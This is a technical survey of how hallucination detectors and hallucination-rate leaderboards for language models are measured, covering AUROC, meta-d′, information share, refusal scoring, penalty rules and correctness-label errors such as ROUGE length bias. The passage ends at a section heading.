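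Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks: judging the tone of a sentence, telling spoken from written sentences, and detecting whether the word "the" had been deleted. Each model answered 10,000 or 20,000 items per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so no model made full use of its evidence.

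The second-order AUROC largely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the AUROC differed significantly between tasks but the ratio did not. In one comparison, DeepSeek judging tone had a higher AUROC than Mistral telling speech from writing because DeepSeek's task was easier, but Mistral had the higher ratio.

The ratio depends on the assumed normal curves, and Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the belief that the ratio is independent of d′ and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

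### Measures for open-ended questions

Most tests of hallucination detectors use open-ended questions, where d′ has no clear meaning. A model asked for the capital of Australia does not classify a stimulus as one of two kinds, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′.

Some researchers instead use "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds. Cacioli objects that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction and doesn't measure how much of its evidence the model uses.

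*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) uses this mapping for six models and reports ratios from 0.62 to 0.92. Some ratios are well below 1 because the paper applies different thresholds to the same confidence ratings when computing the two quantities. But the results support the objection in another way. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its ratio gives a d′ of roughly 1.9 to 2.0 for all six, although their accuracies range from 68% to 81%. The ratio therefore does little to correct for accuracy, and it ranks the six models in the same order as AUROC.

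Cacioli instead measures how much a confidence score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct:

information share = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness).

H is the entropy of correctness, the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct before the confidence score is known. It is 1 bit when half the answers are correct and 0 when all are. I is the mutual information, the average reduction in that uncertainty once the score is known. The share I/H is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Calculating it doesn't require normal distributions or a two-choice task.

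The four open models in Cacioli's study answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from NQ-Open at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Cacioli sorted the token-probability scores into eight bins. These are the results at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Information share, TriviaQA | Information share, NQ-Open |
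|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On TriviaQA, confidence was most informative in the least accurate model and least informative in the most accurate one. On NQ-Open, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's confidence was the most informative and Mistral's the least. The NQ-Open figures therefore do not support Cacioli's description of Gemma as the least informative on both datasets.

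Information share also varied by topic. All four models had their lowest share on science and technology, and Gemma's ranged from 0.079 there to 0.275 on popular culture. Two models tested on different mixes of topics could therefore have different information shares because of the topics alone.

Raising the temperature made all four models less accurate. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, the information share varied by at most 0.027 for three of them. For Llama-3-8B-Base it varied by 0.103, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. One possible reason is that a higher temperature adds random errors with low token probabilities, which are easy to detect. This would reverse the pattern in the opening example, though the study does not sort errors by type.

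The information share does not fully separate detection from accuracy either. For the three-score detector from earlier sections, it falls from 0.28 at a base accuracy of 0.70 to 0.21 at 0.95, even though the scores separate wrong answers from correct ones equally well in both cases. In Cacioli's data, the information share also ranks the models in the same order as AUROC on both datasets, so in practice it added little to AUROC.

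Cacioli argues that the measure predicts how much a model gains from withholding its least confident answers. With half the answers withheld, accuracy rose by 26.3 points for Llama-3-8B-Base, 24.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 17.4 for Gemma. The models' information shares follow the same order. But the less accurate models also had more room to improve. A perfect ranking would have added 47.8, 41.6 and 37.3 points, so the three models achieved 55%, 59% and 47% of the possible gain, which puts Llama-3-8B-Instruct first by that standard.

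A simpler option is to compute a d′ for the second-order task alone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* does this by asking a model a trivia question and then, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. If a "no" counts as a flag, the published figures imply these detection and false-alarm rates:

| Model | Accuracy | Self-reports that match the outcome | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Second-order d′ |
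|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 23% | 5% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 91% | 12% | 3% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 47% | 16% | 0.95 |

Gemini's self-reports match the outcome most often, mainly because it nearly always reports knowing the answer and is nearly always right, but its d′ is the lowest of the three models. GPT-5.2 and Claude have almost the same d′, although Claude reports not knowing far more often. This d′ therefore separates sensitivity from the reporting threshold, but unlike the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, it does not adjust for how well the model does the first-order task.

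### When accuracy falls by more than detection

Asking a model the same questions in several languages can change its accuracy a great deal without changing the model, which gives another way to examine the relationship. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four Llama and Mistral models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They translated simple factual questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The table gives averages over the four models for questions about the capitals of places such as countries and counties.

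| Language | Accuracy | AUROC, classifier on activations | AUROC, SelfCheckGPT | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| German | 64% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Accuracy fell by two-thirds from English to Urdu, but the classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.70. On questions about which country a place is in, accuracy fell from 78% in English to 51% in German, while the classifier's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90.

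Datta and colleagues conclude that detection declines much less than accuracy. That holds for the classifier but is less clear for semantic entropy, whose score fell from 0.71 to 0.59. This drop removed 57% of its advantage over the chance level of 0.5, while the classifier lost 31% of its advantage.

The result was also weaker on multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy in science and mathematics fell from 61% in English to 42% in Bengali, and the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.66. Mistral-7B got only 23% of the Bengali questions right, about what guessing among four options would give, and the AUROC was 0.52. If a model is guessing, its correct answers are right by chance and may not differ from its wrong ones in any way a classifier can detect. AUROC can therefore depend as much on the kind of correct answers a model gives as on the kind of errors it makes.

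The classifier's stability also depended on retraining it in each language. Datta and colleagues tested another version, which reads the output of the model's attention layers. They trained it on English answers about capitals and tested it on the other languages. Its average AUROC in Urdu was 0.52, compared with 0.70 after training on Urdu and 0.67 after training one classifier on all five languages together. The models' activations still contained information about errors in Urdu, but a detector trained only on English could not use it.

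### Does answering well require judging well?

Kalai and colleagues prove a link between how often a model makes errors and how well it can tell valid statements from false ones. They consider a base model, which has been trained to imitate a large body of text but not yet to be a helpful assistant. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of false ones.

The model then takes a test. Half the statements are valid and come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are drawn at random from E. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The theorem says that

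error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

Half of the test statements are valid and half are false, so twice the misclassification rate equals a + b, where a is the share of false statements that the model accepts and b is the share of valid statements that it rejects.

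1. The model accepts a × |E| false statements and gives each a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore generates one of them with a probability of at least a.
2. A share b of the training text is at or below the threshold, so at least b − δ of the model's own output is too. Valid statements can account for at most |V| / |E| of this, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false.
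3. Adding the two parts gives an error rate of at least a + b − |V| / |E| − δ.

Suppose a model accepts 10% of false birthdays and rejects 20% of true ones. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| / |E| is about 0.005. If δ is 0.01, the model must give a false birthday at least 28% of the time.

In the language of detectors, a is the share of false statements missed and b is the false-alarm rate. A base model with few errors must therefore be good at this test, which suggests that answering and judging improve together. But the theorem has several conditions:

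- The training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when it does.
- False statements greatly outnumber valid ones. Otherwise |V| / |E| is large and the bound says little.
- The model is well calibrated at the threshold, so that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining leads to this, but later training can undo it. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large.

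For multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and C options, a version of the bound can be proved without δ. The error rate is at least 2 × (1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could achieve with any threshold. With four options, the factor is 1.5.

The theorem does not show how well a detector will do on the model's own answers, because its test uses random false statements rather than ones the model generated. A model can reject 363 of the 364 wrong birthdays for a person and still accept the remaining one. The theorem also assumes error-free training text, which excludes misconceptions that a model learns from its data. These may be among the hardest errors to detect.

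### Making the comparison fair

To compare detectors, researchers should run them all on the same stored set of answers. Any difference in AUROC then comes from the detectors, as in the test by Bouchard and Chauhan described earlier. Researchers can repeat the test on other models' answers to see whether the result holds. Zhou and colleagues did this, using 15 models both to write solutions and to judge them. This design shows which judge is better on a given writer's solutions and which writer's errors are harder for a given judge to catch.

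All the models should answer the same questions, in the same language and with the same sampling temperature. If the detector uses stated confidence, the models should also state it on the same scale. When Dai and Wang changed the scale from 0–100 to 0–20, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ for Llama-4-Maverick rose from 0.82 to 0.89.

Models get different questions wrong even when they all answer the same set, so researchers should break the results down by difficulty or type of error. Zhou and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models over 64 attempts each, then sorted the questions into four equal groups. This is better than using each model's own success rate, which could make the same question easy for one model and hard for another. For each question, they also chose four correct and four wrong solutions from each model where possible, so that accurate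 and inaccurate models contributed similar numbers of errors.

To separate types of error, Tan and colleagues built one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. But the types should not depend on the score being tested. Sorting errors by whether the model repeats them gives semantic entropy a built-in disadvantage, which sorting by subject or question difficulty avoids.

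Researchers can use the AUROC for each error type to calculate what the overall AUROC would be if every model made the same mix of errors. In the opening example, the detector scores 0.95 on easy errors and 0.50 on misconceptions with both models. Weighting these scores by two-thirds and one-third gives 0.80 for both models, which correctly shows that the detector has not changed. The calculation needs enough errors of each type. The more accurate model makes only 20 easy errors in 1,000 answers, so a fair test of a detector on an accurate model may need many thousands of questions.

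## Do published hallucination rates of models measure detection?

Some leaderboards publish a "hallucination rate" for each language model they rank. A model that may say "I don't know" has a kind of built-in detector, because declining to answer works like flagging the answer it would have given if it had to. The detection rate is the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withholds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of would-be correct answers that it withholds. The model's base accuracy is the share of questions it would get right if it answered them all.

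### How AA-Omniscience scores a refusal

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models cannot search the web, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partly correct" covers answers that are right but not at the required level of detail, such as 25 instead of 24.8. The benchmark reports three main figures:

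- **Accuracy** = correct answers / all questions.
- **Net score** = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions.
- **Hallucination rate** = incorrect answers / all responses that are not correct, including refusals.

On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, 12%. Since 21% of its responses were not correct, its hallucination rate was about 12 / 21 = 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

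Fable's hallucination rate is 57%, although only about one in eight of the answers it gave was wrong. The rate is high because its denominator excludes correct answers. Fable got so many questions right that few responses remain, and more than half of those are wrong answers.

Other models had the lowest hallucination rates: 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly or detecting which of its answers would be wrong. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0, and one that declines most questions at random can also have a low rate. Suppose a weak model would answer 5% of the questions correctly if it attempted them all, but it declines 92% of them at random. It then answers 0.4% of all questions correctly and 7.6% wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 7.6 / 99.6, or about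 8%.

Before version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, another tiny model. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to identify its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate its confidence.

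The net score gives less credit for declining, since a model that refuses every question scores 0. In 2025, a score of 0 would still have placed fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at the time, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, for a net score of about −6.

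### The correct answers a model withholds

The hallucination rate resembles a miss rate, the share of would-be wrong answers that a detector fails to catch. But its denominator includes every refusal, even on questions the model would have answered correctly. Nobody sees what the model would have answered when it refused, so a false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from the leaderboard.

Two hypothetical models, each given 1,000 questions, show how much a published hallucination rate can obscure about detection. The selective model declines only when it would be wrong. The random model would get 800 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines half at random.

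| | Selective model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 400 | 400 |
| Answered wrongly | 100 | 100 |
| Declined, would have been wrong | 500 | 100 |
| Declined, would have been correct | 0 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Net score | 30 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 17% | 17% |
| Detection rate | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0 | 0.50 |

The three published figures are identical, although the random model's refusals carry no information about its errors.

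For Fable 5.2, the published figures only set limits on its detection and false-alarm rates. It declined at most 9% of the questions. If it would have answered all of these incorrectly, its detection rate was 9 / 21 = 43% and its false-alarm rate was 0. If it would have answered them all correctly, its detection rate was 0 and its false-alarm rate was 9 / 88, or about 10%. Its net score of 67 doesn't determine these rates either, since most of those points come from what the model knows. Had Fable answered every question, it would have scored between 58 and 76, so its refusals may have raised or lowered its score by up to 9 points.

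The hallucination rate can even rise when a model correctly answers questions it used to decline. This affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Raschka (2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the "non-hallucination rate" makes up 5%. If the latter is 1 minus the hallucination rate, Fable would lose points by answering more questions correctly. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, it correctly answered one more that it now declines. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 12 wrong answers would be out of 20 questions not answered correctly instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points.

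### Asking again without the option to refuse

An evaluator can estimate the missing numbers by asking the model the questions it declined again, with a prompt that demands an answer. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* and count any refusal in the second run as a wrong answer. This fills in all four rows of counts in the table above, so the evaluator can calculate the detection and false-alarm rates.

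Pan and colleagues summarise the four counts in a **Refusal Index**, the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two are unrelated. One response per question doesn't reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues assume that the model's hidden tendencies to decline and to err follow a joint normal distribution, and find the correlation that makes the four counts most likely. This assumption is hard to check on a single table because, once the overall refusal and error rates are fixed, only one number is left to fit, and many other distributions could match it equally well.

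A better test is whether the index stays the same when a model becomes more cautious. Pan and colleagues asked five models questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, using four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Across the prompts, the standard deviation of the refusal rate averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 19% for the share of attempted answers that were correct and 9% for the Refusal Index. The index varied more for Gemma-3-12B, at 23%. Across all 16 models in the study, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index.

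Asking again may not produce the answer the model withheld, because a prompt that forbids refusal can change how the model reasons, and sampling adds randomness. On yes-or-no questions, a model that can only guess would be right half the time when forced to answer, so half of its sensible refusals would count as false alarms. Pan and colleagues add that the method needs models that follow instructions well, and larger datasets than a simple measure of accuracy does.

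A rough version of this calculation is possible for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran the model on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to always make its best guess.

| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about guessing | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
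| Told to always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

If the instruction changed only whether the model answered, and we count the remaining refusals as wrong, then the model withheld correct answers to 21.8 − 16.0 = 5.8% of the questions, a false-alarm rate of 5.8 / 21.8 = 27%. It withheld wrong answers to another 57.4% of the questions. It would have got 78.2% wrong without the instruction, so its detection rate was 57.4 / 78.2 = 73%.

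By Artificial Analysis' formula, the model's hallucination rate was 20.8 / 84.0 = 25% without the instruction to guess and 98% with it. The 25% is close to the model's estimated miss rate of 27% because these questions were so hard for the model that it would have got few of the declined ones right. Only the prompt changed, so a published hallucination rate depends heavily on how cautious the prompt makes the model, much as a detector's miss rate depends on its threshold.

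### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this scoring, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being correct and therefore an expected score above 0. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

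In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem using two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA. The last two rows come from applying Artificial Analysis' formulas to those results.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Net score | −51 | −4 |
| Hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |

The older o4-mini is more accurate, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The *Nature* article repeats the comparison and calls the newer model GPT-5-mini. Without an instruction about guessing, o4-mini was again more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0%. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from declining questions rather than from having less knowledge.

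The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that has a probability p of being correct can expect p − (1 − p) × L points from answering. This is above 0 when

p > L / (1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets L / (1 + L) = t and solves for L:

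L = t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 0.50 requires a penalty of 1, 0.75 requires 3 and 0.90 requires 9. This is the earlier rule for flagging answers by weighing the two kinds of error, with L as the penalty for a miss and the lost point as the penalty for a false alarm. The evaluator can instead give t points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentive.

AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, so a model benefits from answering whenever its confidence is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5, which would reduce that threshold to one third.

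### Telling the model the penalty

A model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't in the prompt, so Kalai and colleagues propose **open-rubric** evaluations, which state the scoring rule next to the question. To test the idea, they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with and without an added detector. With the detector, the model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and declined to answer otherwise.

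The table shows the average score per question, first without the detector and then with it. A net score of 0.43 here equals 43 on Artificial Analysis' scale.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
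| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt did not state the rule, the detector lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the second answer raised both scores, but the gains in accuracy did not come from detecting errors and declining. The stated rule for accuracy tells the model never to decline, so in that test Kalai and colleagues replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers.

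The results without a stated rule allow an estimate of how good the consistency check was, because they show the same answers before and after it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so the check withheld about 14% of its correct answers. Subtracting the net scores from the accuracies shows that wrong answers fell from 0.28 to 0.09, a detection rate of about 68%. The same calculation gives these figures for all four models:

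| Model | Declined before the check | Detection rate of the check | False-alarm rate of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 4% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 33% | 8% |

The check caught about two-thirds of the errors for three models but only a third for Claude. Claude had already declined a third of the questions by itself, which may have removed many of the errors that the check would otherwise have caught. A detector should therefore not be required to reach the same detection rate on a model that often declines as on one that answers every question.

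Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models generally declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative average scores at both penalties, so each would have done better by refusing every question. Stating the rule does not fully reproduce ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, but it lets an evaluator vary the model's caution. A run with no penalty would estimate which answers the model would get right, and runs with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 would show which answers it withholds. Together, the runs would give three points on the ROC curve of the model's built-in detector.

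## How do errors in the correctness labels change a detector's score?

Every measure so far assumes that the correctness labels are right. These labels come from a person, from a formula that compares an answer's wording with a reference answer, or from another language model, and all three make mistakes. Random mistakes pull a detector's AUROC towards 0.5. Mistakes that depend on something the detector also tracks, such as answer length, can make a useless detector look good.

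### Random errors

Let U be the detector's true AUROC. Suppose a fraction a of the answers labelled wrong are really correct, and a fraction b of the answers labelled correct are really wrong. The evaluator computes AUROC from pairs of one answer labelled wrong and one labelled correct:

- In a share (1 − a)(1 − b) of the pairs, both labels are right, and the answer labelled wrong has the higher score with probability U.
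- In a share ab, both labels are mistaken, so the two answers have swapped places and the probability is 1 − U.
- In the remaining pairs, one label is mistaken. Both answers are then really correct or both really wrong, and the probability is ½.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (U − 0.5).

With a true AUROC of 0.85, a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the measured value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.675.

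*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula. It assumes that mislabelled correct answers have the same distribution of detector scores as other correct answers, and likewise for wrong answers. Every detector's advantage over chance then shrinks by the same factor, so the best detector still ranks first on average as long as a + b is below 1. Similarly, according to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), a 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues showed that maximising AUROC in training on labels with such errors leads to the same classifier as maximising it on clean labels.

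Even random errors make AUROC depend on the model's accuracy, however. Suppose a labeller mislabels 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the detector's true AUROC is 0.85 throughout. For 1,000 answers:

| Base accuracy | Labelled wrong | Of these, really correct | a | b | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 340 | 70 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 140 | 95 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

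The more accurate model gives so few wrong answers that most of the answers labelled wrong are actually correct. The detector therefore seems to get much worse when the model improves, although neither the detector nor the labeller has changed.

### Errors that the detector shares

Suppose a model gives 700 correct answers and 300 wrong ones, and half the answers in each group are long. A detector that scores long answers 1 and short ones 0 has a true AUROC of 0.5. The labeller marks every wrong answer as wrong, but also marks every long correct answer as wrong.

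That puts 650 answers in the group labelled incorrect, and 500 of them are long. The 350 answers labelled correct are all short. The detector appears to catch 500 / 650 = 77% of hallucinations with no false alarms, and its measured AUROC is 0.88. By the formula above, random errors would have left the AUROC at 0.5.

A common labelling method makes similar errors. **ROUGE-L** finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words in that sequence and the share of the reference's words in it. Evaluators often label an answer wrong if the score is below a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5.

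In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) describe a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". Only one of the answer's 12 words matches the reference, "1813", so its ROUGE-L score is 2 / 13 = 0.15 and the correct answer is labelled wrong. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, any answer of six words or more fails. ROUGE-L can also pass wrong answers. If a series has 24 episodes, the answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

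### ROUGE against a judge

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the choice of labels matters by scoring the same detectors against two sets of labels. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answer between 3,600 and 4,200 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, and the other came from GPT-4o-mini, which judged each answer against the reference answer.

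They tested six detectors. Perplexity is based on the answer's average token probability. Length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy measure uncertainty across ten sampled answers, and Eigenscore measures how much the activations for those samples vary. The last two, eRank and LogDet, measure how spread out the activations are within one answer. The baselines were the answer's length and the average length of the samples. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets when the prompt contained no example answers.

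| Score | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
| LogDet | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.520 |
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
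| Average sample length | 0.864 | 0.645 | 0.780 | 0.680 |

Answer length detected hallucinations best in both models under the ROUGE labels, while semantic entropy did best under the judge's labels. Eigenscore had the highest average of the six detectors on Mistral under ROUGE, and its correlation with answer length on that model was 0.89. Some scores fell with the judge's labels, but three of the six detectors did slightly or clearly better on Llama.

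The study's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC for perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and Janiak and colleagues divide the difference of 0.268 by the lower figure. Dividing by the original 0.852 gives a drop of 31%. Perplexity lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5.

Random label errors cannot explain why perplexity's AUROC was 0.852 with the ROUGE labels but 0.584 with the judge's. Mistral's accuracy on these questions was 7.8% by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge. If the judge's labels were right, at least 34% of the answers that ROUGE labelled wrong were correct. Random errors on that scale would have lowered the AUROC from 0.584 to about 0.56, so ROUGE's errors must have been correlated with the detector's scores.

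The gap narrowed when the prompt included five examples of short answers, which encouraged the models to imitate the format of the references. Semantic entropy on Mistral then averaged 0.750 with ROUGE labels and 0.732 with the judge's labels. In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. The AUROC on NQ-Open against ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

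The evidence that the judge is better comes from 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, which three people checked. They agreed with 74% of the judge's "wrong" labels and 40% of ROUGE's. Both methods labelled as wrong 96% of the answers that the people considered wrong. But Janiak and colleagues focused the sample on cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the figures do not show how often either method errs on ordinary answers.

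The judge's precision was also only 0.74, meaning that about a quarter of its "wrong" labels were mistaken. If the same were true on the full dataset, and the mistakes were random, perplexity's true AUROC would be about 0.61. That is still much closer to the 0.584 measured with the judge's labels than to the score measured with ROUGE's.

Another dataset, not selected for disagreements between ROUGE and a judge, also suggests that ROUGE is a poor guide to correctness. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) wanted to collect many hallucinations for people to label, so they kept only questions on which a large model's answer scored below 0.1 on ROUGE. They then added two other models' answers to the same questions. People found hallucinations in only 35% of the resulting answers.

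### Length bias in detectors and labels

Santilli and colleagues scored eight detectors on four models and four datasets, using seven labelling methods and keeping everything else the same. Both the AUROCs and the ranking of the detectors changed with the labelling method. The researchers attributed this to response length, which affects both the correctness labels and the detectors' scores.

Some detectors are built in a way that makes their scores depend on answer length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while twenty give 0.12. A detector that flags low-probability answers will therefore tend to flag long ones. In the experiments, the absolute rank correlation between this score and length was 0.9.

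To check the labels, four people assessed each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how strongly some labelling methods correlated with answer length and how well they agreed with the people. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the people themselves was 0.83 to 0.86.

| Labelling method | Correlation with answer length | Kappa with people |
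|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word representations) | −0.7 | 0.13–0.16 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore (a model trained to check consistency) | −0.1 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 0.0 | 0.80–0.85 |

The models had to answer in full sentences, which lowers their ROUGE-L scores when the references are short. ROUGE-L recall avoids this penalty because it measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could raise its recall by listing several possible answers.

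Biased labels can also affect what a detector learns during training. Santilli and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on activations twice, once with ROUGE-L labels and once with the judge's labels. The first classifier's scores had an absolute correlation of 0.7 with answer length, while the second's had none. The first classifier had apparently learned from the ROUGE-L labels to recognise long answers.

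The two studies disagree about how well answer length predicts errors once the labels are better. With the judge's labels, Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last among the scores they tested. Janiak and colleagues found that it still had an AUROC of about 0.64 on both models, and that wrong answers tended to be longer. One possible reason is that Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. A new detector should beat answer length on the same labels before anyone concludes that it recognises falsehood.

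### How well do automatic metrics agree with people?

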